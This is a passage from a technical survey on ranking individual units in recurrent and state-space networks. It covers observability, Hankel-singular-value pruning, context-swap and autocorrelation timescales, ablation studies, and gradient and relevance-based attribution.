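If two such networks give the same outputs for every input sequence, they have the same weights up to the order and signs of the units. A two-unit network then has only eight equivalent versions, from two orders and four choices of sign. In *Recurrent Neural Networks*, Albertini and Dai Pra show that tanh meets the condition on the activation function and that no polynomial does. They also treat networks that mix linear and nonlinear units. These have infinitely many equivalent versions, but they form a much smaller set than those of a linear network, which allows any invertible Q.

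If a network meets the theorem's conditions, its function determines which unit settles most slowly, so it makes sense to study individual units. Reordering the units doesn't change which one is slowest, and flipping a unit's sign changes only the sign of its delta response.

The theorem does not justify inferring a unit's importance from its response. A tanh unit with a readout weight of 0.0001 and no connections to other units can meet every condition of the theorem, and its activation can vary by almost 2, yet fixing it at zero changes the output by less than 0.0001. This is possible because the conditions concern whether certain weights are zero or equal, while importance depends on how large the effects are.

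The theorem also doesn't cover networks that agree only approximately. For small values, tanh is nearly linear (tanh(0.1) is 0.0997), so if a network's units stay within ±0.1, a rotated copy will give almost the same outputs with quite different units. The two networks are distinct under the theorem, but training to minimise prediction error may barely favour one over the other.

Networks trained separately on the same task usually reach different solutions. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* compares such networks by behaviour, dynamics and weights. Larger networks and structural regularization, which constrains the network's structure during training, made the solutions more alike in all three respects. More complex tasks made the dynamics more alike but the weights less so. A unit ranking therefore describes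 one trained network, and a second training run may divide the computation among units differently.

### Observability and its limits

Hasani and colleagues call observability the first necessary condition for interpreting a dynamical system analytically. Their supplement gives a test of observability for simple recurrent networks with a suitable activation function, such as tanh. With one input channel, the input weights must be nonzero and differ in absolute value, W must have a nonzero determinant, and every unit must have a nonzero readout weight to at least one output.

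This test comes from a theorem in Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*. Given the conditions on the activation function and input weights, a network is observable exactly when two statements hold:

1. No state other than zero gives zero under both W and C.
2. No group of units has readout weights of zero throughout while sending nothing to units outside the group.

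The supplement mistakenly treats the two statements as equivalent. A counterexample is a network of two units that feed only themselves, each with weight 1, where only the first reaches the output. The first statement holds because W maps only the zero state to zero, but the second fails because the output carries no information about the second unit. The practical test is still valid, because a nonzero determinant guarantees the first statement and the nonzero readout weights guarantee the second.

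The nonlinearity makes observability easier to achieve. The original pair has readout weights of 1 and −1. If its input weights are 1 and 2, an input of 1 makes the linear network output −1 whether it starts from (0, 0) or (0.5, 0.5), and no later input would distinguish the two starting states. With tanh, the outputs are −0.20 and −0.09, because the curve compresses the two units' values by different amounts.

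Albertini and Sontag also give a procedure for finding units that cannot affect the output. It starts with the units that have a nonzero readout weight, adds every unit that feeds into one of them, and repeats this step until there are no new units to add. Deleting all the other units does not change the output for any input, even if one of them has the largest step response in the network. In practice the procedure will seldom find such units, because ordinary training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero.

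Hasani and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't enough for LSTMs. The gates multiply signals together, and the regions in which a cell is observable are "challenging to define analytically". Even a proof of observability, which the step and sine tests are meant to replace, would not have ranked the cells. Observability is a yes-or-no property of the whole network, and a readout weight of 0.0001 satisfies it as well as a weight of 1.

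### A score that includes input, memory and readout

Control theory has a measure that covers much of what a response statistic omits. Take a single linear state that interacts with no others:

```
h(t) = a h(t−1) + b x(t)
y(t) = c h(t)
```

Here a is the decay factor, between −1 and 1, b is the input weight and c is the readout weight. Two quantities describe the state's links with the outside:

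- P = b² (1 + a² + a⁴ + …) = b² / (1 − a²) measures how strongly inputs drive the state. It is the variance of h when the input is random noise with variance 1.
- M = c² / (1 − a²) measures how strongly the state shows in the output. It is the sum of all later squared outputs when the state starts at 1 and receives no more input.

The square root of their product is the Hankel singular value, |bc| / (1 − a²). It is large only if the input affects the state and the state affects the output. A long memory raises both factors.

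If b and c are 1 for both states, a slow state with a = 0.95 scores 1 / 0.0975 = 10.3 and a fast one with a = 0.5 scores 1 / 0.75 = 1.33, so the slow state ranks first. Reducing the slow state's readout weight to 0.1 lowers its score to 1.03 and moves it to second, although its settling time and delta response don't change. The slow state ranks first as long as its |bc| is more than 13% of the fast state's.

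Rescaling a state doesn't change the score, because multiplying b by 10 and dividing c by 10 leaves bc the same. The score therefore doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale that makes amplitude unreliable.

In a network of several states, P and M become matrices, called Gramians, which solve

```
P = W P Wᵀ + U Uᵀ
M = Wᵀ M W + Cᵀ C
```

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The Hankel singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PM, and they stay the same under any change of coordinates. For the original pair with all input and readout weights equal to 1, they are 20.5 and 0, whether one uses the original units or the rotated ones. This is correct, because only the sum of the units matters. However, the value 20.5 belongs to a direction in the hidden state, and neither of the original units can claim it.

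Engineers use these values to shrink linear systems through balanced truncation. They choose coordinates in which P and M are equal and diagonal, then drop the coordinates with the smallest values. Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, state that the error in the output is at most twice the sum of the dropped values, multiplied by the size of the input, where size means the square root of the sum of squares over time. This bound can be close to the actual error. For example, dropping the only state of a system with a = 0.95 and b = c = 1 causes an error of up to 20 times the input, and the bound is 20.5 times. Settling time and amplitude do not provide such a bound.

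The score still doesn't measure importance for a particular task, because it doesn't depend on which inputs the network will receive. A state with a = −0.95 has the same Hankel value as one with a = 0.95. The first responds strongly to an input that alternates in sign, but a constant input of 1 brings it only to 0.51, compared with 20 for the second, so the two would have very different effects on slowly changing data.

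### Pruning state-space layers by their scores

Recent sequence models have made these scores practical again. A state-space layer is a recurrent layer whose recurrence is linear, with the nonlinearity applied outside it. Control theory therefore applies directly to each layer, although not to the full stack.

Chahine and colleagues compute the Hankel values at intervals early in training, drop the weakest directions by balanced truncation, and then continue training. On CIFAR10, a set of small images that the network reads as sequences, they started with 384 states per layer. Models cut to about 93 states reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for models that started at that size and 86.5% for full-size models. On sequential MNIST, models cut from 256 states to about 13 reached 95.9%, compared with 92.6% for small models trained directly. Each figure is the mean of the best three of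 five runs.

The gain did not appear on every task. On Pathfinder, a task of tracing lines in an image, models cut to about 35 states reached 96.6% accuracy, while models trained at that size reached 97.3%. Chahine and colleagues say such cases occur on tasks where accuracy hardly depends on the number of states. Their experiment measures importance only loosely, because the network can adjust its remaining weights after each cut.

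Removing weak directions early in training makes sense only if the order of the values is fairly stable. In an eight-state layer trained on sequential MNIST, the order settled after a short initial period, and weak directions rarely became strong later. This stability is an empirical finding, because the theory only limits how much each value can change at each update to the size of the change in the underlying matrix.

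Schwerdtner and colleagues found that ordinary training spreads the Hankel values widely, so that few directions are negligible. They then penalised the sum of the values during training, which made the layers up to ten times more compressible while keeping accuracy high.

Both methods rank directions and mix the original states when they cut. *AIRE-Prune* (Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) avoids this mixing to keep W diagonal, so that each state feeds only itself and the layer runs fast. It scores each state by the total energy of its response to a single pulse, which is b²c² / (1 − a²) with one input and one output. An earlier method, LAST, uses the largest factor by which a state can amplify any input, |bc| / (1 − |a|). For positive a, b and c, this factor is the state's delta response, b / (1 − a), multiplied by its readout weight, c.

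The choice of formula can decide the ranking. Take a slow state with a = 0.95 and bc = 0.2, and a fast one with a = 0.5 and bc = 1:

| Score | Formula | Slow state | Fast state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse energy | b²c² / (1 − a²) | 0.41 | 1.33 |
| Hankel singular value | bc / (1 − a²) | 2.05 | 1.33 |
| Largest amplification | bc / (1 − a) | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The fast state scores higher on energy, and the slow state scores higher on the other two measures. Energy suits inputs that resemble random noise, while the largest amplification suits the worst case, which for these states is a constant input.

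Padhy and colleagues tested their score on six tasks from the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long sequences. Without retraining, they removed 60.8% of the states on average and lost 0.29 percentage points of accuracy, while LAST removed only 33% and lost 0.52 points. Testing without retraining gives better evidence about importance because the remaining weights cannot adjust to compensate for the removed states. But on four of the six tasks, accuracy after pruning matched the original to two decimal places, including on Pathfinder, where 80% of the states were removed. One would expect pruning to change at least a few answers, and those changes would have to cancel exactly to leave accuracy the same, so the result needs independent replication.

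On the benchmark's image task, Padhy and colleagues removed 65% of the states without losing accuracy, but Schwerdtner and colleagues lost accuracy when they compressed ordinary layers, trained without their penalty. The two groups parametrised their layers differently, which may explain part of the difference. A layer's output can also change considerably before the final classification changes.

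Scoring each state separately also misses interactions between states. Suppose two states have the same decay of 0.95 and the same input weight of 1, but readout weights of 1 and −1. Each has a Hankel value of 10.3 on its own, but their outputs always cancel, so both Hankel values of the pair are zero. Schwerdtner and colleagues point out that the full calculation includes such interactions even when the states don't feed each other. Padhy and colleagues instead add up the separate energies as an approximation. If both readout weights were 1, the states would be redundant, which tests on groups of units can detect.

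All these formulas need a constant decay factor. In an LSTM, the forget gate takes the place of a and changes with the input at every step. Mamba, a state-space model, presents the same difficulty because its dynamics also depend on the input. Chahine and colleagues propose averaging the dynamics over inputs before computing the score. Padhy and colleagues pruned Mamba layers, removing 80% of the states on the image task with a loss of 0.85 points, but they leave to future work a score that accounts for the changing gates.

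## Measuring unit timescales in the running network

Other units can make a unit much slower or faster than it is on its own, as in the pair whose sum took 45 steps to fade although each unit alone settled in 4. To include this influence, one can leave the unit in the network and measure how long past input affects its activity. One can replace the past input with different input and see how long the unit's activity stays different, or record the unit for a long time and compute how quickly its activity stops resembling its earlier values.

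### The same words after a different context

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, adapted the context swap from brain research. In the original experiment, two groups of people followed the same stretch of a story after different openings, and the researchers measured how long each brain region took to respond alike in both groups. For the language version, they used the word-level LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues had found the number units, a model with two layers of 650 units trained on Wikipedia. The procedure has four steps:

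1. Take a long sentence from *Anna Karenina* in which ", and" joins two parts. The words before the join are the context, and the words after it are the shared segment.
2. Run the network on the intact sentence and record every unit at each word of the shared segment.
3. Replace the context with a passage from elsewhere in the novel and run the network again. Do this for 30 random contexts.
4. For each unit and each shared word, average the absolute difference in activity between the intact and the random runs.

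Chien and colleagues used 77 sentences, with contexts longer than ten words and shared segments longer than 25 words. They kept only sentences that the model predicted reasonably well, because it had not been trained on the novel.

During the shared segment the input is the same in both runs, so any difference in a unit's activity must come from the context. In a linear network the input cancels exactly. If h and h' are the hidden states in the two runs, then

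```
h(t) − h'(t) = W ( h(t−1) − h'(t−1) )
```

and the difference fades at rates that depend only on the recurrent weights. In an LSTM cell whose gates and candidate values agreed in both runs, the difference after k words would be the starting difference times the product of k forget gates. In practice the gates differ a little for as long as the hidden states do, and the measurement includes this effect as well.

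### From a fading difference to a timescale

To get one number per unit, Chien and colleagues fit the falling difference with a logistic curve,

Y(x) = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))) + d,

where x is the position in the shared segment, L the height of the drop, k its steepness, x₀ its midpoint and d the level that remains. The timescale is the time to half-maximum, rounded up to a whole word. A difference that keeps 90% of its size at each word halves in 6.6 words, whereas the same decay needs 22 steps to complete 90% of its change. Timescales from the context swap are therefore not directly comparable with settling times.

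The published formula for the half-maximum looks wrong for the slowest units. It sets the target at half of Y(0) − Y(24), but the level halfway between the start and the end is half of Y(0) + Y(24). The two levels are the same if the difference has vanished by word 24. But if the difference shrinks by 3% with each word, 48% of it remains at word 24. It reaches the halfway level after 10 words, but the formula's target only after 44, well beyond the shared segment. Chien and colleagues note that some slow units still differed considerably after more than 20 words, so the values at the top of the ranking depend on which version their code uses. The order is more reliable than the values, because both versions rank slower units higher when the decay is exponential.

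The half-maximum doesn't depend on how large the difference was at the start, so a unit's arbitrary scale doesn't distort this ranking the way it distorts rankings by amplitude. But a unit can also rank high when the context hardly affects it, as long as the small effect fades slowly.

Of the 650 units in the upper layer, 635 were usable. The logistic curve did not fit one of the others, and the remaining 14 had either no difference before the shared segment or a difference that grew during it. About 70% of the usable units had timescales below 3 words, and about 13% had timescales above 7. Since the timescales are whole numbers, roughly 445 units share the values 0, 1 and 2, so the ranking separates individual units only among the slowest 30% or so.

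A character-level LSTM with 1,024 units in its top layer had a similar distribution of timescales. More than 63% of its units had timescales below 3 characters, fewer than 15% were above 10, and the slowest unit took 50 characters to reach its half-maximum. In both models, the upper layers kept traces of the context longer than the lower ones.

### When the timescales hold and when they collapse

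Chien and colleagues repeated the measurement with 500 sentences from Wikipedia, and the new timescales correlated with the old ones at r = 0.82. Cutting sentences after the 15th word, instead of at ", and", gave r = 0.83, although the timescales of several units changed noticeably. These correlations are good for a measurement on single units, but they leave about a third of the variance unshared, so two units with neighbouring ranks could easily swap ranks on another text.

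Chien and colleagues also measured timescales when the context ended in a full stop, by taking 100 pairs of consecutive sentences from the novel and replacing the first sentence of each pair. Most units now had timescales near zero, including most of those that had kept their context for many words within a sentence. The slow units therefore hold a value until the sentence ends and then drop it, rather than forgetting at a fixed rate. The gates of an LSTM make this possible. A timescale derived from the bias of the forget gate cannot show this behavior, because it gives each unit the same value for all texts.

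The choice of cut can affect the measured timescales of single units for a similar reason. A unit that stores whether the subject is singular or plural should update when a new clause brings a new subject, which often happens just after ", and". Its measured timescale then reflects the grammar of the test sentences as much as any property of the unit. The timescales measured for these number units were only about 3 words.

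Chien and colleagues also shuffled the words of the intact context instead of replacing them. They found that most units had about the same timescale as before and concluded that the units' memory of the context depends largely on which words occurred in it. The timescale alone can't establish this, since it measures how fast a difference fades and not how large it is. A unit that registered only which words occurred, regardless of order, should show almost no difference between an intact and a shuffled context. The more useful result is that almost all the slow units had longer timescales after a replaced context than after a shuffled one. Chien and colleagues suggest these units as candidates for studying how the network represents syntax.

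### Slow units and their connections

In the brain, regions with many connections tend to have slower activity. To test whether this also holds for the LSTM, Chien and colleagues examined the 1,300 weights through which each unit acts on the input and forget gates of its layer. They counted a weight as strong if it was more than five standard deviations from the mean of that unit's weights. Only 258 of the 845,000 weights qualified, fewer than one for every two units.

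Units with longer timescales tended to have more strong weights (r = 0.31). The correlation was 0.30 with a threshold of three standard deviations and 0.35 with four, and in the character-level model it was 0.24. An r of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variance, so timescale poorly predicts how many strong weights any one unit has. A weight also counts as strong only relative to the other weights of the same unit, so a unit whose weights are all large may have no strong ones.

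The link between timescale and connectivity was absent in two other language models. The correlation was −0.10 in a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM with two gates per unit, and −0.05 in an LSTM with 100 units per layer. Both models did have a small group of slow units, like the original. Chien and colleagues trained both models without tuning them, and the GRU predicted text much less well than the original LSTM, with a perplexity of 118 against 52. (A perplexity of 118 means the model is as uncertain as in a choice among 118 equally likely words.) Weaker training may explain the missing correlation, but the correlation may also be peculiar to the original model.

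A GRU trained for about ten passes through the text had fewer slow units than the fully trained version, which suggests that at least some of the long timescales come from learning.

### Removing controllers and integrators

Chien and colleagues then chose two small groups of units for ablation. To find the "controllers", they kept the 258 largest weights to the gates and looked for a core in which every unit has at least five links to other members. This gave nine units with medium to long timescales. The ten "integrators" have the longest timescales in the network and outgoing weights that resemble the layer's average pattern.

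They removed each group in turn and recorded how the probability of the correct next word changed, over 100 batches of 1,000 words. For comparison, they removed the same number of random units from the same layer. The table gives the difference from random removal as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, here across batches. A negative value means removing the group did more harm than removing random units.

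| Group removed | All words | Last word of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 controllers | −4.85 | +0.67 |
| 10 integrators | +2.50 | −0.34 |

Over all words, losing the units with the longest timescales did less damage than losing random units. It did slightly more on the last words of sentences, where Chien and colleagues expected long context to be most useful. Losing the controllers did far more damage than losing random units over all words, but less on last words. The paper's main text mentions the two negative values, and the two positive ones appear only in the appendix.

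Cohen's d doesn't measure how much the probabilities changed. Averaging over 1,000 words removes most of the random scatter, so even a tiny effect can give a large d if it is steady. With batches of 10 words, the same effect would give a d about ten times smaller. The two columns also have different scales. If sentences average 25 words, a batch contains only 40 last words, so an effect of the same size per word would give a d about five times smaller in the right-hand column. On that assumption, −0.34 is less negligible than it looks.

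The result is also less certain than its p-value of 0.017 makes it look. The test treats the text batches as the repeated observations, so it accounts for variation between texts but not between random groups of ten units. The appendix describes the baseline as "a random set of units", and another set might have been slightly more harmful on last words, which could reverse the sign. This is much less of a concern for the −4.85 for the controllers.

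The ablation shows rather clearly that ranking units by timescale does not rank them by importance. The ten units with the longest timescales mattered less for predicting text than units drawn at random, at least on average over all words. The group that did matter was found by analyzing the weights, and it did not consist of the slowest units.

### Timescales from autocorrelation

The context swap needs two runs with matched inputs. Neuroscientists usually have a single recording, from which they compute the autocorrelation, the correlation of a signal with a delayed copy of itself. For a unit with activity h(t), recorded for T steps with mean h̄ and variance s², the autocorrelation at delay k is

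A(k) = Σ (h(t) − h̄)(h(t−k) − h̄) / ((T − k) s²).

The autocorrelation A(k) is 1 at a delay of zero and falls as the unit's activity becomes less similar to its past activity. For a single linear unit that keeps a fraction f of its value at each step and receives unrelated random inputs, A(k) is f^k, so the decay gives the unit's time constant.

Zeraati and colleagues divide the methods for estimating a timescale from this curve into two families. Some methods make no assumption about the curve's shape and take the delay at which it falls to 1/e or to one half, or add up its positive values. Others fit a formula, such as one exponential or a sum of several. The methods in the first family agree on simple signals. With f = 0.95, the curve reaches 1/e after 19.5 steps and its values sum to 20. With f = −0.95, the influence of past activity fades equally slowly, but the activity alternates in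 sign, so the curve is already below 1/e at a delay of one step, while its positive values sum to about 10. Such a unit would rank among the fastest by the 1/e method and somewhere in the middle by the sum.

Short recordings make slow units look faster than they are. The formula subtracts the mean of the recording, which in a short recording includes part of the slow fluctuation. For the unit with f = 0.95 and a recording of 100 steps, subtracting the mean removes about 31% of the variance and lowers the whole curve, which then reaches 1/e after roughly 11 steps instead of 19.5. A unit with f = 0.5 loses only about 3% of its variance. The bias therefore compresses the top of a ranking, where the slow units are. Zeraati and colleagues explain that it also affects fitted exponentials, and they recommend simulating recordings of the same length from a model with known timescales and matching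 these to the data. For an artificial network, it is easier to run it for longer.

A slow input causes the opposite error. A unit that merely copies its input has no memory, but it has the input's autocorrelation and so looks slow when the input changes slowly. The context swap avoids this error because both runs receive the same input, so the copying unit shows no difference between them. With autocorrelation, one has to drive the network with inputs that are independent from step to step. In real neurons, the timescales of spontaneous activity and of responses to a stimulus both increase from sensory to higher brain areas, but Zeraati and colleagues report that the two do not correlate across single neurons. A ranking from one condition may therefore poorly predict a ranking from the other.

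### Intrinsic and effective timescales in trained networks

A unit's intrinsic timescale depends only on its own parameters, while its effective timescale describes its activity in the running network. (Neuroscientists also use "intrinsic" for the timescale of spontaneous activity, which does include the influence of other neurons.) Khajehabdollahi, Zeraati and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent mechanisms for long timescales depend on training curriculum and affect performance*, separated the two in networks of 500 units with the update rule

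```
h_i(t) = φ( (1 − 1/τ_i) h_i(t−1)
            + (1/τ_i) ( Σ_{j≠i} W_ij h_j(t−1) + U_i x(t) + b_i ) )
```

The function φ leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. Training adjusts the weights and each unit's intrinsic timescale τ_i, which cannot go below 1. A unit with τ_i = 1 keeps none of its previous value, and one with τ_i = 2 keeps half. W has no self-connections, so any memory beyond τ_i has to come from loops through other units.

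To measure the effective timescale, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues fed the network random bits for 100,000 steps in each of ten runs and averaged each unit's autocorrelation. They fitted the average with one exponential and with a sum of two, and kept whichever fit better after a penalty for extra parameters. If they kept the sum of two, they took the slower timescale as the effective one; otherwise they set the effective timescale equal to the intrinsic timescale, τ_i. The procedure can therefore never return an effective timescale shorter than τ_i, although other units can in principle speed a unit up, as in the pair of units with opposite inputs.

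The networks learned two memory tasks on streams of bits. In N-parity, the network outputs whether the last N bits contain an odd number of ones. In the delayed match-to-sample task, it outputs whether the current bit equals the one N − 1 steps earlier. Training began at N = 2 and moved to the next N once accuracy reached 98%. Under the single-head curriculum, the network had to solve the task only for the current N. Under the multi-head curriculum, it gained a readout for each new N and had to keep solving the task for all smaller N.

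In networks trained with the single-head curriculum, the intrinsic timescales grew and became more varied as N increased. With the multi-head curriculum, the mean intrinsic timescale fell towards 1, so individual units retained almost no memory by themselves. The effective timescales still increased with N, levelling off at very large N, because these networks held their memory in the connections between units. The multi-head networks also performed better, reaching an N of at least 100 on both tasks, compared with about 35 on parity and 90 on matching for the single-head networks.

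Experiments that fixed τ during training support this reading. When Khajehabdollahi and colleagues fixed τ at 1 for every unit, multi-head networks did as well on parity as they did with trainable timescales, but single-head networks did much worse. Fixing τ at 2 or 3 made the units slower and sharply reduced the performance of multi-head networks.

### One ranking with opposite meanings

The study also includes an ablation by rank. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues removed individual units from among the 20 with the longest and the 20 with the shortest intrinsic timescales, without retraining, and computed

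relative accuracy = (accuracy after − 0.5) / (accuracy before − 0.5).

Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, so this score is 1 if the removal leaves accuracy unchanged and 0 if it reduces the network to guessing. For example, a fall in accuracy from 98% to 74% gives a score of 0.5.

For small N, removing a unit from either end of the ranking reduced accuracy by less than 1%. At N = 30 on the parity task, removing a slow unit from a single-head network reduced accuracy much more than removing a fast one. In multi-head networks, removing a fast unit did more damage, but the losses were smaller overall. The more important units were therefore at opposite ends of the ranking in the two groups, although the task and ranking method were the same and only the training curriculum differed.

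Part of the contrast comes from the range of the timescales. The 20 slowest units in single-head networks had intrinsic timescales 2.7 times as long, on average, as those in multi-head networks, so the two groups of slow units are not directly comparable. In multi-head networks, the fastest units have τ = 1, close to the network average, so removing one is much like removing an ordinary unit. The comparison covers four networks per curriculum and two simple tasks on random bits.

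Khajehabdollahi and colleagues ranked units for ablation only by intrinsic timescale. They did not test whether units with long effective timescales are the important ones, a natural question for multi-head networks, whose memory depends on interactions between units. Many units may have long effective timescales because they take part in the same slow pattern, in which case the slowest unit by this measure need not be more necessary than the others.

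The evidence is mixed on which kind of timescale is better for memory. Zeraati and colleagues cite the curriculum study as a sign that memory through connections may be more robust, and multi-head networks tolerated random changes to their weights and timescales better than single-head ones. But their review also describes several studies in which spiking networks improved when training could adjust each neuron's time constant. Longer and more varied time constants helped these networks even when they did not match the task's timescale.

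### Work since 2024

*Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks* (2024) also uses trainable timescales on N-parity but adds units as the task gets harder. Training starts with a module of 5 to 20 units that solves N = 2, and each later module specialises in one additional value of N. Ranking all the units in such a network by timescale would mix units that serve different readouts. A unit in the N = 3 module may be essential to the N = 3 readout even if its timescale is among the shortest in the network.

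Some networks keep information without any slow decay. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) describes two forms of short-term memory across more than 35,000 trained networks. Some networks used slow-point manifolds, regions of the hidden state in which activity barely moves. Others used limit cycles, closed loops that the activity follows repeatedly. Small changes in the task, such as an added period after the response, could change which form was more common.

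A limit cycle can make measurements of single-unit timescales misleading. Suppose a unit's activity follows a sine wave with a period of 20 steps, and the network stores information in the phase of the wave. The unit's autocorrelation falls to 1/e after about 4 steps, which would place it near the fast end of the ranking. But two runs that start at different phases stay different indefinitely, so a context swap would show a difference that never fades and place the same unit near the slow end. The context swap would be the more accurate measure of memory in this case.

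Livi (2026), in *Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks*, derives each unit's timescale from its gates by averaging the logarithm of the fraction of the unit's content that survives each step, then dividing −1 by that average. This avoids the error of averaging the gates themselves. For a gate that alternates between 0.99 and 0.5, the mean gate of 0.745 gives a time constant of 3.4 steps. The mean logarithm gives the correct value of 2.8 steps, since 49.5% of the content survives every two steps. Livi studies how far back a training signal reaches, and his timescale leaves out the paths through other units. It is therefore closer to an intrinsic timescale than to an effective one, although it uses the gates as they behave in the running network.

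His experiments show when such timescales differ enough to rank. He trained networks of 512 units to predict a value that depends on inputs between 8 and 640 steps back, with ten random starts for each architecture. When the gates stayed frozen at their starting values, the timescales remained in a narrow cluster in all ten runs. They stayed there even when he added random noise with occasional very large jumps to the slow units' training updates. One trainable gate shared by all units also gave a narrow cluster. Only the architecture with a separate trainable gate for each unit developed a broad spread with a long tail of slow units. Within a narrow cluster, the ranking depends on small differences that another training run or another text could reverse. When the spread is broad, the slow units form a distinct group, so ablating them can test whether the network needs them to use distant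 inputs.

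## Attributing the output to units with weights, gradients and probes

Attribution scores start from the network's output, unlike step responses and timescales, while probe-based scores start from a label, such as the tense of a verb.

### Direct contribution

The simplest attribution score is the direct contribution C_i h_i(t), a unit's readout weight times its activity. A unit with a large amplitude but a tiny readout weight gets a suitably small score. However, the direct contribution covers only the step at which the network gives its output, so if a unit affected the output by acting on other units at earlier steps, those other units get the credit.

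Two units and two steps are enough to show this:

```
h1(1) = tanh( x(1) )
h2(2) = tanh( w h1(1) )
y(2)  = h2(2)
```

Unit 1 receives the input at step 1 and feeds unit 2 with weight w. Unit 1's readout weight is 0, as are all weights not shown. With x(1) = 1 and w = 1, unit 1 reaches 0.762 and unit 2 reaches 0.642, which is also the output. The direct contribution is 0.642 for unit 2 and 0 for unit 1, but the output would be 0 if unit 1 had stayed at 0.

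### Gradient times activity change

The gradient includes the path through unit 2. The slope of tanh at unit 2 is 1 − 0.642² = 0.588, so a small change in unit 1 at step 1 changes the output by 0.588 times as much. Multiplying this slope by the change in unit 1's activity from a reference value, here 0, gives unit 1 a substantial score of 0.588 × 0.762 = 0.448.

For a simple tanh network with one output at the last step T, a single backward pass gives the scores of all units:

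```
g(T) = Cᵀ
g(t) = Wᵀ ( (1 − h(t+1)²) ⊙ g(t+1) )
s_i  = Σ_t g_i(t) ( h_i(t) − r_i )
```

Here g_i(t) is the rate at which the output changes with unit i at step t, and r_i is the unit's reference activity, usually zero or its mean.

Summing the scores over time counts some of the output more than once. In the example, the scores of 0.448 and 0.642 add up to 1.09, more than the output of 0.642, because the sum counts the same signal in unit 1 at step 1 and again in unit 2 at step 2. A unit that holds a value for ten steps can get ten times the score of a unit that relays it for one step, even if the output depends equally on both. Averaging over the steps wouldn't help, since it divides every score by the same number.

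The gradient also describes only small changes. Setting unit 1 to zero lowers the output by 0.642, so the score of 0.448 is 30% too low. With w = 5, unit 2 reaches 0.999, where tanh is almost flat, so unit 1's score falls to 0.0075, even though removing unit 1 would still take the output to 0. Integrated gradients, another method, averages the gradient as the activity moves from its reference value to its actual value. It gives unit 1 the full 0.642 in the first case and 0.999 in the second, but it requires many backward passes instead of one.

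### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation replaces gradients with shares. One first unfolds the recurrent network, so that each time step becomes a layer with its own copy of every unit. The relevance starts at the output, and each unit passes its relevance back to the units that feed it. In the simplest rule, the share of unit k's relevance that goes to unit j is

h_j W_kj / Σ_m h_m W_km.

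In the two-step example, unit 1 is the only source of unit 2's activity, so it receives all of unit 2's relevance whether w is 1 or 5. The flat part of the tanh curve therefore does not reduce unit 1's share.

Shares become unreliable when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 1.0 and −0.9 add up to 0.1, so their shares are 10 and −9. The ε rule, a common variant, adds a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the shares shrink to 5 and −4.5, but they add up to only 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost at this unit. The αβ rule divides the positive and negative contributions separately, then multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative ones by −β. Its shares add up to α − β, which is 1 only if β = α − 1.

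These totals matter a lot in a recurrent network because the same rule applies at every step. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* with a network of 16 linear hidden units trained to classify sequences of 100 steps. Every element is the same symbol except the one at step 80, which takes one of two other values and determines the correct class. The network reached 100% accuracy, so a good explanation should point to step 80.

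They applied the αβ rule with α = 1.5 and β = 0, once unchanged and once with the shares rescaled to add up to 1. The rescaled version gave step 80 much more relevance than any other step. Without rescaling, the relevance exploded towards the start of the sequence. Relevance that stays in the hidden state can grow by a factor of 1.5 with each step back, or by a factor of up to 8 × 10¹³ over the 79 steps from step 80 to step 1.

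Xiong and colleagues chose a rule that would show the problem, and they note that most common rules are normalised, at least approximately. They also scored the inputs at each step rather than hidden units. Still, a hidden unit's score summed over time would have the same problem, because the earliest steps would dominate it. A rule can be checked for this by adding up the relevance at each step, including what has already gone to the inputs, and seeing whether the total stays constant.

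Xiong and colleagues' framework also has a definition that avoids counting a signal repeatedly. It follows every path from an input to the output through the unfolded network and divides the path's relevance equally among the neurons on it. Adding up the relevance of a unit's copies over all time steps gives one score per unit, and the scores of all units and inputs sum to 1. A unit that holds a value for a long time still receives more relevance than one that relays it briefly. They leave a systematic study of this definition to future work.

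LSTMs pose another difficulty because their gates multiply signals. One rule that Xiong and colleagues describe assigns all the relevance of such a product to the value and none to the sigmoid gate. The "controllers" whose removal did so much damage in the language model of Chien and colleagues had strong weights to other units' gates. This rule would ignore their influence through those gates, which a gradient includes.

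Xiong and colleagues compared relevance with the effects of removing neurons, but only in networks without recurrence. In a small digit classifier, the relevance of pairs of neurons in two layers correlated at 0.95 with their interaction, which is the part of the removal effect that depends on both neurons. The sum of the neurons' activations correlated with the interaction at only 0.15. The drop in output after removing both neurons, a direct measure of their importance, correlated with it at just 0.20. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method finds interactions, and does not show that relevance ranks single units well.

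### Label sensitivity

A direct contribution belongs to one input and one step. To rank units for a whole task, Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, averaged it over words. They trained an LSTM with 50 units to find names in news text. The network gives each word one of nine labels: the beginning or the continuation of a person, place, organisation or miscellaneous name, or "not a name". They defined the sensitivity of unit i to label j as the unit's mean contribution to that label's score on words that receive the label, minus its mean contribution on all other words. Since the readout weight is constant, this equals

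s_ij = C_ji × ( mean of h_i where the network predicts j − mean of h_i elsewhere ).

A unit that always adds the same amount to a label gets a sensitivity of zero, which makes sense because a constant contribution doesn't help tell words apart. Most other units had quite uneven sensitivities across labels. One had a sensitivity of 1.81 to the continuation of a person's name and 0.72 to its beginning, but at most 0.09 to any other label. Another had no sensitivity above 0.10. One unit ranked first for all three of the labels that mark the continuation of place, organisation and miscellaneous names.

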